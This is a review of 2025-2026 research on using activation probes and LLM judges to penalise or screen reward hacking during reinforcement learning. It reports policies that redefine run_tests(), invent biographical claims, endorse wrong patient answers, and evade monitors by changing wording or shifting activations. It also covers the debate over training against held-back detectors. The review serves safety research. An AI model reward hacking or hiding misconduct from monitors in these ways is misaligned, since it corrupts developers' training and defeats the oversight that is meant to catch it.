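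In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that the mutual information reward can favor details about the output that are unrelated to the misconduct. They instead trained models on pairs of prompts, one of which contained an addition such as a suggested answer or a reason to deceive. They tried three methods, including supervised training on reasoning that explains how the addition was used or rejected. All three generally improved the judge's results on a separate benchmark.

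Fu and colleagues also show that such improvements are difficult to measure. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time when the prompt suggests it and 30% of the time otherwise. The suggestion accounts for at least half of those wrong answers, but nobody can tell which ones. If the judge reports the suggestion's influence in half of them, it may have caught every answer that the suggestion caused, or none. The usual score is based on the more favorable possibility, so Fu and colleagues also report a score based on the less favorable one. For one model trained with their third method, the usual score rose by 12 points on logic questions while the less favorable score fell by 6.

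## Probes and judges as penalties in reward hacking experiments, December 2025 to November 2026

In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, the model writes no reasoning before it answers, so a detector has to work from the finished answer or the model's activations. The researchers carried out 670 training runs in three environments, including the one where a policy can pass any coding problem by redefining run_tests(). They varied the detector, the penalty and the problem difficulty, and checked the results against ground truth.

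### How the conclusions changed in a year

The first results, posted in December 2025, were encouraging. None of the three runs that used a probe as the penalty ended in hacking, and none produced more than three successful hacks among about 51,000 rollouts. Penalties also limited hacking better than screening, which drops flagged rollouts from the update. Hacking exceeded 20% of responses in four screening runs but only one penalty run. However, screening interfered less with learning, and at the same detector accuracy, the share of problems solved was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties.

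*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* appears to be an interim version of the same project. It adds a medical chat environment and reports that the best methods matched training without a loophole, with no significant rise in hacking. By November 2026, Wong and colleagues were more cautious, concluding that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. They recommended screening over penalties when the detector is a probe.

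| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Coding | Coding, medical chat, biographies |
| Runs per condition | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 (200 for biographies) |
| What the coding probe learned from | Hacks of this loophole and two similar ones | Unrelated examples of deception and sycophancy |
| What the judge's prompt describes | Several coding hacks, including this one | Reward hacking in general |
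| Result of a probe penalty | No run ended in hacking | Most runs ended in hacking |

Much of the difference probably comes from the detectors. The December probe and judge used specific information about the loophole, while the November detectors were closer to what a developer would have for an unknown loophole. The longer training and extra seeds also gave rare failures more chance to appear.

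In the November paper, a coding run counts as hacked if hacks outnumber correct solutions during training, or if the policy collapses into useless answers.

### Why the standard probe and judge failed

The standard setup subtracts 3 points from any flagged rollout, the same amount a correct solution earns. Most runs still ended in hacking. Policies trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than policies trained without the loophole.

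Part of this failure doesn't require any evasion. The opening section compared the average rewards for a hack and an honest attempt under the probe. With the judge added, the comparison looks like this:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

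With the probe penalty, hacking earns a higher average reward than not hacking from the start, even if the policy does nothing to evade detection. With the judge penalty, the two averages are almost equal, so even a small loss of recall makes hacking more rewarding. The policies did learn to evade both detectors, but weak penalties also contributed to the hacking. A developer who saw only the final hacking rate could easily attribute it all to evasion.

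### Two ways to get past a probe

A probe's score depends on the text of the answer and on the activations the model produces while writing it, so a policy can evade the probe by changing the text (semantic evasion) or the activations (representation evasion).

To separate the two, Wong and colleagues keep a copy of the original model. They run the policy's answers through both models and apply the same probe to each set of activations. If the probe misses hacks even on the original model's activations, the evasion is semantic. The difference between the scores measures representation evasion:

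representation drift = score on the trained model's activations − score on the original model's activations

With invented scores and the probe's threshold of 0.48, three hacks might look like this:

| Hack | Original model's activations | Trained model's activations | Drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hack, early in training | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | Flagged |
| Hack in a different style | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | Missed through semantic evasion |
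| Open hack, late in training | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 | Missed through representation evasion |

In all the runs with a probe penalty, the policy first learned to hack in ways the probe already missed (semantic evasion), and its activations drifted only after hacking had become common. This order makes sense because the policy can find a different style of hack by sampling, while a shift in activations takes many updates to build up. Someone who tested only the final model would see both semantic evasion and drift, and might wrongly conclude that the drift had made the hacking possible.

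By the end, the average drift was −0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). The probe's scores run from 0 to 1, so this drift is enough to push many hacks below the threshold. Wong and colleagues say this result contradicts an earlier probe study by Taufeeque and colleagues, because an ordinary reward penalty was enough to produce representation evasion.

### Whether the penalty caused the drift

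A reader of the December post asked whether the policy had learned to get around the probe or whether "that was just drift". Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights whatever the reward is, so a probe fitted to the original model might slowly stop working even if the reward didn't depend on the probe.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from screening, in which the researchers used the probe to drop rollouts instead of penalizing them. Some policies still learned to hack, but their activations showed no drift, so learning to hack is not enough to cause drift.

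The location of the drift also suggests that the penalty caused it. The model has 36 layers, and the penalty used a probe on layer 22. The researchers had trained similar probes on four other layers, which were not used in the reward. Scores fell sharply at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18, but didn't fall at layer 9 and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. Drift from training in general would be unlikely to concentrate around the one layer whose probe affects the reward.

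In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied two other small models in an adapted version of the same coding environment. They looked for the direction in the models' activations that separates sentences about taking shortcuts from sentences about doing a task properly. Training without a detector hardly moved this direction, whether or not the model learned to hack. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after training was at least 0.99, where 1 means no change. But the activations for a particular hack can move along a direction that stays the same, so this is only indirect evidence about how training changes those activations.

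The paper's text gives no figure for drift in runs without a detector, which would be the most direct test. Still, the evidence favors the penalty as the main cause.

A probe can prevent hacking and still stop working as a detector, so drift doesn't always mean that the policy is hiding something. The researchers trained another probe on hacks from three unmonitored coding runs, then used it as a penalty in repeats of those runs and in seven runs with new seeds. It suppressed hacking in both groups. The repeated runs showed no drift, but the new ones drifted by −0.32, more than the runs where the standard probe had failed.

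After the run mentioned earlier, in which a sensitive probe raised only false alarms, the researchers tested the probe on stored hacks and found that its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the policy had later started to hack, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks.

### How the judge lost accuracy

An LLM judge has no access to the policy's activations, so only a change in the text can lower its score. The researchers used a language model to list features of the policy's answers, then measured how often each appeared in hacks with and without a judge penalty.

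| Feature of the hack | Share of hacks without a judge | Share of hacks with a judge penalty | Judge's accuracy when the feature is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that the code is broken or unfinished | 42% | 6% | Higher |
| Explains the solution after the code | 5% | 29% | Lower |
| Prints labeled test results | 5% | 21% | Lower |
| Introduces the code with some text | 20% | 37% | Higher |

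Admissions nearly disappeared, much as the agent in OpenAI's experiment stopped mentioning its hacks in its reasoning. Here the admissions were mostly comments in or around the code. The judge had instructions not to trust comments and explanations, but these still affected its verdicts.

These features explain only a small part of the judge's failures. The strongest correlation between any listed feature and the judge's accuracy is 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Some changes, such as the increase in introductory text, made hacks easier to catch. The policy may have learned something that the list doesn't include, or many small changes may together have caused the failures.

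The researchers gave four judges the same prompt and found that the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. On stored rollouts, GLM 5.1 had a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 4.2%, almost the same as Qwen3 235B. But policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for policies trained against Qwen3 235B and about 12% for the untrained model. Comparing the two judges on stored rollouts would not have predicted this difference.

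Reasoning before giving a score made the Qwen3 235B judge more accurate at the end of training and the GLM 5.1 judge less accurate. When it reasoned, GLM 5.1 seemed to be more easily misled by comments that justified replacing the tests.

Evasion also carried over to three judges that had no influence on training. The estimates of how much accuracy these judges lost come from three runs and are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 48% for GLM 5.1. Even so, using a model from a different company clearly didn't make the judges independent. The researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might reduce the overlap.

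### Detectors whose errors follow no pattern

To test how much the pattern of a detector's errors matters, Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors by flipping each rollout's true label at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The policy can't learn to evade such a detector, because every kind of hack is equally likely to escape.

The reward values show how effective such a detector should be. If it is 90% accurate, it flags 90% of hacks. A flagged hack earns 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 and a missed one earns 3.5, so the average is

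0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 more if it is correct, which happens 35% of the time. The detector also wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, at a cost of 3 points each:

0.5 + 3 × 0.35 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.25

These are the two figures in the paper. Its explanation mentions false alarms only on correct attempts, but that would give about 1.45, so the figure of 1.25 must also include false alarms on failed attempts. The same calculation for the other detectors gives:

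| Accuracy | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt | Solve rate above which honesty pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | None |

In general, a policy gets more reward from honesty than from hacking when the solve rate is more than twice the detector's error rate. At a solve rate of 35%, the detector must be more than 82.5% accurate, so 70% isn't enough.

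The artificial detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real probe and judge, even though the probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. The real detectors had mostly failed, so this result doesn't show that 70% accuracy prevents hacking. Wong and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness and the lack of pattern in its errors matter more than its accuracy before training.

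That conclusion needs a small correction, because accuracy doesn't measure how well a detector deters hacking. The deterrence condition depends on recall minus the false positive rate, which is 80 points for the 90% detector, 40 for the 70% detector, 41 for the probe and 64 for the judge. The probe therefore gave about as much deterrence as the 70% detector, so its poor result is weak evidence about patterns. The judge's result is better evidence. The judge began with a clear advantage over the 70% detector but did no better in training, probably because the policy learned which hacks the judge missed.

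Random detector errors also protect against the policy collapsing into useless answers. The detector flags trivial programs as often as serious attempts, so the policy gains nothing by writing trivial ones.

Detector penalties don't rule out hacking. In December 2025, one of three runs with a 90% accurate detector still ended in hacking, although honest attempts earned more reward on average. On problems the policy couldn't solve, an honest attempt earned at most 0.5 and a hack earned 0.8 on average, so training reinforced the hacks. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but would also have penalized honest attempts more heavily when the detector wrongly flagged them.

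### Stronger penalties suppress hacking but wear out the probe

The researchers varied the detector's influence by changing its threshold, the size of the penalty, and whether the penalty was fixed or progressive, meaning that it grew with the detector's score. To put these settings on one scale, they divided the average penalty size by the average remaining reward over the first 20 training steps. They call this ratio monitor reward dominance.

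The policy hardly hacks in those first steps, so the ratio mainly measures false positives. The standard probe flags about 10% of honest rollouts and each flag subtracts 3 points, so the average penalty is about 0.3. The untrained model's average reward is about 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1, so the ratio is about 0.26. At the most sensitive threshold, with a false positive rate of 40%, the ratio rises to about 1.1, and penalties are about as large as the rest of the reward.

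Higher ratios were correlated with less hacking (−0.65) and with more drift in the probe's scores (−0.24, since drift is negative). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the correlation with hacking compares whole configurations, which averages out differences between runs. Still, the weaker correlation with drift suggests that factors besides the size of the penalty help determine how far the activations move.

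When the penalty was small or recall was low, the policy hacked openly. With the probe at its strictest threshold, for example, a penalty of 3 lowers the value of a hack by only 0.37 points relative to an honest attempt, while hacking offers an advantage of 1.95 points. Training can therefore make hacking common without the policy first learning to disguise it.

At the other extreme, four of ten runs collapsed when the researchers doubled the penalty and made it progressive. A progressive penalty reduces the reward for almost every rollout, and at this strength the average penalty was almost as large as the reward for a correct solution. Answers from collapsed runs included a program that returned its input unchanged. Collapse was rare overall, with 12 cases in 670 runs, and two of those were unrelated to a detector. Runs that collapsed against a probe had an average drift of −0.62, more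 than twice that of ordinary runs with the standard probe.

### What screening prevents

Screening kept the probe working, and the probe's scores showed no drift, but some policies still found hacks that it missed. Screening had no benefit with a judge.

The absence of drift under screening makes sense because screening removes flagged rollouts from the group, so training does not move the policy away from them. Under a penalty, a flagged rollout stays in the group and scores below the rest, and training moves the policy away from whatever set off the probe, including the pattern of activations. Because screening removes flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them, it also never discourages a hack. It only stops flagged hacks from being rewarded, and any hack the probe misses receives the full reward.

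Even when the researchers used perfect labels to screen out every true hack, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They counted a rollout as a hack only if its solution failed the original tests, so a rollout that solved the problem and also redefined run_tests() stayed in training and earned 3.5 points. Training therefore reinforced redefining the function, which produced a hack whenever the policy couldn't solve the problem. In the shorter December runs, perfect screening had left a hacking rate of only 0.9%, although the researchers had already noticed that attempts were becoming more common.

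Screening out too many rollouts causes a different problem. In one December run, the probe eventually removed more than half of them. With so few left in each update, the hacks it missed had a large influence, and hacking became dominant.

Although the advice changed between December and November, penalties suppressed hacking better than screening did in both sets of results. The November paper adds that penalties can damage the probe, which matters to a developer who wants to keep using it. It recommends screening with a very sensitive threshold, so that the detector also removes most of the hacking attempts that screening with perfect labels left in.

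### Easier problems

Easier problems reduced hacking in runs with a detector, as they did in the runs without one described earlier. In runs where hacking still took over, it did so about 70 steps later on average. The final policies also solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems.

To check whether slower learning had only delayed hacking, the researchers extended the runs on the easiest set of problems from 400 to 800 steps, and hacking rates hardly changed.

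Wu and Tang tested the cause more directly by keeping the problems the same and limiting how many correct solutions could count in each update. The lower they set this limit, the sooner hacking took over. This supports the idea that policies turn to hacking when honest solutions earn too little reward. On difficult problems, the models first tried to replace the tests but wrote new ones that their own programs failed. They then went back to solving problems, earned little reward, and returned to hacking with tests that checked nothing. On easier problems, only the weaker of their two models returned to hacking.

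A developer can't always choose easier problems, since the purpose of training is usually to teach a model things it can't yet do. Wong and colleagues recommend starting with easier problems and adding harder ones later, which might help, but they didn't test that order.

### Medical answers and invented biographies

The researchers then applied what they had learned to two other environments. They lowered the detector's threshold to raise recall, replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and replaced probe penalties with screening.

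In the medical environment, a patient asks a question and suggests an answer, which is wrong half of the time. A response earns 1 point if it agrees with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient, so the hack is to endorse the patient's wrong suggestion. The standard probe didn't reduce hacking, and the standard judge reduced it somewhat. With the changes, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points for the probe and 23.2 for the judge compared with training without a detector, both to the level seen in training without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, and the judge didn't lower it.

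The probe's success is surprising because it was a poor detector. At the lower threshold, it caught 75% of hacks but flagged 48% of innocent answers. The easier questions probably helped. The untrained model answered about 25% of the standard questions correctly, so an honest answer earned about 0.25 points on average, half as much as agreeing with the patient. It answered about 56% of the easier questions correctly, so honesty earned slightly more than agreeing even without a detector. The researchers removed the changes one at a time and found that each had contributed.

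In the biography environment, the policy writes a paragraph about a famous person. The reward combines the number of factual claims, the share that Wikipedia supports, and writing quality. The loophole is that the number of claims counts double, so the policy learns to invent details. A biography counts as a hack if it has many claims and Wikipedia supports less than 20% of them.

| Policy | Claims, as a share of the maximum of 15 | Share of claims supported | Quality score |
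|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The improved judge lowered the hacking rate by 86.2 percentage points, to zero by this definition. But about two thirds of the remaining claims had no support, compared with half after training without the loophole. Not all of the unsupported claims are false, since the checker used only the beginning of each Wikipedia article.

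The improved probe lowered hacking by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of hacks in stored examples but only about 30% of those in training. Its false positive rate on stored examples was 32%. If that rate stayed the same in training, the probe flagged hacks no more often than it flagged honest biographies, and no penalty or threshold based on its score could have made honesty more rewarding than hacking.

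In these tests, the developer had help that might not be available in practice. The researchers chose several detector thresholds using examples of the hacks they wanted to catch. They also studied only one small model, and each environment had one known loophole with reliable labels. They expect real reward hacks to be more varied, and larger models may find more sophisticated ways to evade a detector.

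### Penalizing a shortcut direction

Wu and Tang used their shortcut direction as a detector. They wrote pairs of similar sentences about subjects other than programming, with one sentence describing gaming a measure and the other describing doing the task properly. The direction is the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence, and a rollout's score is how far its activations point in that direction. Wu and Tang describe taking the activations from the end of the prompt, but all rollouts in a group share a prompt and would get the same score, so they presumably mean the end of the response.

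Their method, advantage modification, compares each rollout's score with the average for its group and expresses the difference in standard deviations, z. If z is above zero, the reward becomes

new reward = reward × (1 − α · σ(z))

where σ(z) rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z increases, and α sets the strength. For a successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and z = 1, σ(z) is 0.73. At α = 1, the hack keeps 0.94 points, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. At α = 2, its reward becomes −1.6. This helps explain why the method did little at α = 1, where Phi-4-mini still hacked 84% of the time, but worked much better at α = 2:

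| Model | Training | Hacking rate | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole, no detector | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| | Loophole, advantage modification | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| | No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole, no detector | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| | Loophole, advantage modification | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| | No loophole | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The researchers measured success independently of the detector, by checking whether the models rewrote the tests when they could and how many problems they solved when they couldn't. The fall in hacking is therefore real. The figure for Phi-4-mini may slightly overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose α by comparing results for that model. They then used the same α for Llama-3.2-3B.

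It's less clear why hacking didn't disappear. The remaining hacks might be ones that the direction never detected, or the models might have learned to lower their shortcut scores. Wu and Tang didn't test for evasion in the models trained with the penalty. Their penalty never rewards a low score directly, which they hoped would remove the incentive to suppress it. But penalizing some rollouts lowers the group's average reward, which raises the advantage of the others (as the worked GRPO example showed), so a hack with a below-average shortcut score still benefits.

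### Stress-testing the evaluator

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, use a detector that checks whether a judge's high score for an answer depends on its format or its content. The detector makes several versions of the answer that change only the format, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs, and others that reword the content. If the score depends mostly on the format, the detector flags the answer. The checks add about 2% to training time.

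When the detector flags more than 10% of a sample during training, the system lowers the scores of flagged answers by 20%, switches between judges at random, or removes flagged data. With these measures, human raters preferred the model's answers 60.4% of the time, compared with 52.1% without them. Extra computation without the detector raised the figure only to 54.2%.

The raters' preferences are independent of the detector, but they don't measure honesty, since people may prefer a confident answer that is wrong. The stress test caught only 12% of sycophantic answers, 14% of confident fabrications and 18% of invented citations, because changing the format doesn't expose them. These three behaviors resemble the hacks in the medical and biography environments. Detection rose to between 71% and 75% with an added component that tracks how well the judge agrees with people.

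Akter and colleagues also report 54.6% less reward hacking in games and simulated robots, with a 9.1% loss in performance. They changed several parts of the reward and the training together, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the detector. They don't specify who labeled the episodes after these changes. Experts had labeled 2,156 of the study's 15,247 episodes, and agreement among the detectors determined the labels for the rest, so the reduction may partly reflect which hacks the detectors could identify.

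Their test of evasion also differed from training against a detector. They fine-tuned models with a description of the stress test and instructions to get around it, which lowered the stress test's recall from 79% to 69% and raised its false positive rate from 5% to 12%. A policy trained with the detector's score in its reward would get feedback on every attempt, and might find weaknesses that the description doesn't reveal.

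## The dispute over which detectors to train on and which to hold back, 2025 and 2026

Once a detector is part of the reward, a low alarm rate is weak evidence that the trained model is honest, so developers must decide which detectors to train on and which to hold back to check the result. Mowshowitz's "most forbidden technique" rule would let them train only on the model's final output. Other researchers questioned this rule in 2025 and 2026, and much of the argument was about activation probes.

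### Selecting models or training one to pass

In March 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that using a detector to choose between finished models is very different from training against it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells the example. Developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce aligned models, meaning models that really pursue what the developers intended. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around, because a tiny change to a misaligned model's weights can make it pass without making it any better. With 1,000 ideas, the numbers are:

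| Use of the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back, to reject models that fail | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| Added to training as a penalty | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% |

Rejection works here because nothing has pushed the misaligned models towards passing. A penalty pushes each failing model to the nearest version that passes, which is just as misaligned. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a guess about where training leads, as MacDermott acknowledges.

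MacDermott also concedes that a poor test helps little. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, rejecting models that fail raises the chance of getting an aligned model to 2%. By the same arithmetic, getting above 50% would take seven independent tests of this quality.

The example also treats the ideas as independent. One reply to MacDermott is that they come from one research community and may all fail for the same reason. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do. The average is still 10%, but in either case developers who keep trying will eventually find a model that passes. That model has a 69% chance of being aligned if 20% of the ideas work and no chance if none do, so its overall chance of being aligned is 35%, rather than the 50% in the example.

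### When training on the test gives better odds

The same reply argues that holding a test back isn't always best. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass | aligned) ÷ P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

In MacDermott's example, the ratio in brackets is 9 when developers hold the test back, which turns odds of 1 to 9 that a model is aligned into even odds. Training on the test may reduce the ratio to 1, but it may also produce more aligned models. Training is better if it raises the aligned share from 10% to more than 50%. With the poor test, it only has to raise the share from 1% to more than 2%. Developers therefore lose less evidence by training on a poor detector than on a good one, although a poor detector may also do less to make the model honest.

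Zhou and Tao's penalty on early decisions made some policies mostly honest, but it also left the detector unable to distinguish them from the policies that hacked.

Selecting runs with a held-back detector also requires that some of them be honest. In Wong and colleagues' standard coding environment, every run without a detector ended in hacking, so there would have been no honest run to select. On their easiest problems, 40% of runs without a detector stayed honest. Of the runs that passed a test as accurate as MacDermott's, 86% would be honest.

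Retraining until a model passes also adds cost. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so developers would need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that passes. The reply expresses doubt that companies would discard many expensive runs, and suggests using good tests on cheap trial runs to identify bad training ideas. Developers can also respond to an alarm by repairing the environment, as OpenAI did when its judge found two widespread hacks.

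### Whether probes need special protection

In February 2026 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that research on using model internals in training is reasonable. Nanda pointed out that all alignment training optimizes some proxy for good behavior, and that developers already train on outputs that look good to a judge. Nanda considered it a factual question whether training on internals is worse, and called a ban without evidence an "isolated demand for rigor". Nanda added that internals might help developers specify things that outputs can't show, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched.

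Nanda expected training to take the easiest route to a high reward. The detector therefore has to be very robust if a model can do well only by defeating it, but if the model can also do well honestly, the detector only has to make evasion harder than doing the task honestly. This is close to the deterrence condition for penalties, and the experiments on easier coding problems support it.

Bronson Schoen replied that the reason for protecting internals is to keep a detector held out of training. Activations produce the chain of thought, which leads to the output. Developers who train on outputs can still check the reasoning, and those who train on reasoning can still check the activations. If they train on activations and the bad behavior seems to disappear, they may have no earlier stage to check. Schoen also worried that, in practice, companies use a helpful technique until someone shows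 that it hides misbehavior, and argued that they should first have to show that it doesn't.

Nanda answered that a model's internals can support several kinds of detector. If linear probes stop working after training, nonlinear probes may still work, as may activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Nanda also doubted that much would be lost, because researchers had not yet shown that internals were important for monitoring, except for probes that detect misuse.

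When Wong and colleagues penalized a probe on one layer, scores from probes on distant layers didn't fall in the same way, which fits Nanda's view that detectors can fail separately. But evasion of their LLM judge carried over to three judges not used in training, which supports Schoen's caution.

In July 2026, *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* proposed a compromise based on a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, in which developers may train on any proxy as long as they hold back others that are not correlated with it. Two detectors can be correlated because they miss the same misconduct from the start, or because training against one also damages the other. Developers need to measure both kinds of correlation, since a pair that looks independent on stored rollouts may still fail together in training.

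The post argues that probes are safer to train on than judges of the chain of thought. Developers can hold back probes for other layers, train them on other data, or fit new ones at the end, but no judge of the written reasoning can catch a computation that has moved out of the text. People also read the chain of thought directly, so damaging it hinders them as well as automated judges. However, training against a probe also changes the text. If a policy finds a style of hacking that the probe misses from the start, other probes trained on similar data may miss it too, whatever layer they use.

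### Features as Rewards

Part of the dispute was about Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. In February 2026, a forum user asked in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* whether the company was managing the risks of training on these tools. The most concrete case is *Features as Rewards* (2026), in which Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims.

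Their system works in four steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the system asks the model in a separate context to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for how readable and relevant the text is.
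4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, had labeled the probes' training data using web search. Using Gemini for the reward would have cost an estimated $344,064 over the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,818 for the probes.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction:

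| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the false claims themselves | 13 |

The untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and its corrections inserted into the answer, so most of the reduction after training does not come from a change in what the policy writes on its own.

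The main safeguard is that the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. As in Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors, this prevents the policy from evading detection by changing its internal representations, but the policy can still evade detection by changing what it writes.

Prasad and colleagues found little sign of evasion. The trained policy made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not become vaguer. The reward probes also identified successful corrections about as well from the policy's own activations as from the frozen copy's, although this check used a single run. Gemini judged the final results, so the measure is independent of the probes' scores but not of their training labels. A correction that Gemini wrongly accepts could count as a success in both the labels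 and the final results, though the researchers also checked examples by hand.

Honesty was easy in this task because a model that didn't know a fact could retract its claim and still earn a reward. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* contrasts this with an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, who rewarded a model for harmful responses that a probe failed to flag. No honest response could earn that reward, and the model learned to evade the probe. About 30% of the effect remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so most of the evasion came from changes in wording. Neither experiment resembles training on coding problems that the policy can solve only some of the time.

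### Fixed probes and retrained probes

Nanda was more worried about probes that developers retrain during the run, for example every 100 steps. If the probe stays fixed, the model may only learn to represent hacking in a way that this probe misses, and developers can train a new one afterwards. If they keep retraining the probe, the model gains little by moving the information somewhere a probe can still find it, so it has to either stop hacking or represent hacking in a way that no such probe can read. Retraining could therefore prevent more hacking but also do more damage to later oversight.

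In a toy model with two activation values, the fixed probe uses only the first. A refitted linear probe can use any weighted sum of the two, and a nonlinear probe can also multiply them.

| Activations for hacks | Activations for honest work | Fixed probe | Refitted linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | Works | Works | Works |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Fails | Works | Works |
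| (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | Fails | Fails | Works |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the third row, each value is equally likely to be 1 or −1 for both hacks and honest work, so no weighted sum of the values separates the two. The product of the values does, because it is 1 for hacks and −1 for honest work. In the last row, this layer contains no information about hacking, although another layer might. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three ways to escape a probe: moving the information, encoding it nonlinearly, and erasing it from the layer.

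Libon and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and retrained probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They took two models that comply with harmful requests and trained them to lower a probe's harmfulness score while limiting changes to ordinary answers. With a fixed probe, the models' activations shifted to the side the probe classified as harmless, but the models still gave harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much less common and the models kept most of their general abilities. However, the models rarely refused, and one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

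A similar method made a 14-billion-parameter model lie less under pressure. In both cases, a newly fitted linear probe detected harmfulness or dishonesty about as well after training as before. This supports Nanda's guess that retraining works better, but not the fear that it makes a property unreadable. Longer training or a larger model might still make it unreadable.

Libon and colleagues refitted their probes on the same stored, labeled answers each time, using the current model's activations. This avoids the need to label new answers, a practice from email filtering that would be hard to copy. But refitting this way corrects only for changes in how the model represents familiar text. If a policy learns a new style of hacking, the stored answers contain no examples of it. In Wong and colleagues' coding runs, evasion through the text came first, so refitting on old examples might have been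 too late.

Their method also differs from an ordinary penalty in reinforcement learning. In simplified form, Fel and colleagues split the effect of a probe score D on the model's weights into two parts:

−D × ∇ log π(rollout) − ∇D

The left-hand term makes high-scoring rollouts less likely, and the right-hand term changes the activations so that the same rollouts score lower. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the left-hand term. Libon and colleagues also use the right-hand term by sending gradients through the probe.

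In a reward hacking experiment, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire found that sending gradients through the probe reduced hacking but badly damaged the original detector. A refitted linear probe worked again. Without those gradients, the original probe remained largely reliable in their runs. Wong and colleagues' coding probe is a counterexample, because its scores drifted under an ordinary penalty.

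Probing a frozen copy of the model may be a better choice than probing the policy itself, whether the probe is fixed or retrained. In a repeat of the harmfulness experiment, Fel and colleagues used a fixed direction in a frozen copy's activations as the reward. At the same level of general ability, the resulting policy was less harmful and easier to monitor than policies trained with continuously updated probes. The comparison may not isolate the effect of updating, because Libon and colleagues' method also sends gradients through the probe.

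Wong and colleagues used the policy's own activations rather than a frozen copy's because they considered this more realistic for large training runs. A frozen copy makes the detector less lightweight because it has to process every rollout again. But in a run with KL regularisation, a reference model already processes every rollout to calculate its probabilities. If that reference is the original model, a probe could read its activations with little extra compute.

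A probe's score can also fall when nobody trains against it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probes for information in the prompt while a model trained on a coding reward. The score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a fixed probe, and to 0.792 for a probe refitted at each checkpoint. These probes did not look for misconduct, but the result shows why experiments need a comparison run without a detector penalty.

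### Byrnes's conditional defense

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that straightforward training of language models on interpretability tools is almost certainly a bad idea. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that a different design could avoid the most obvious problem.

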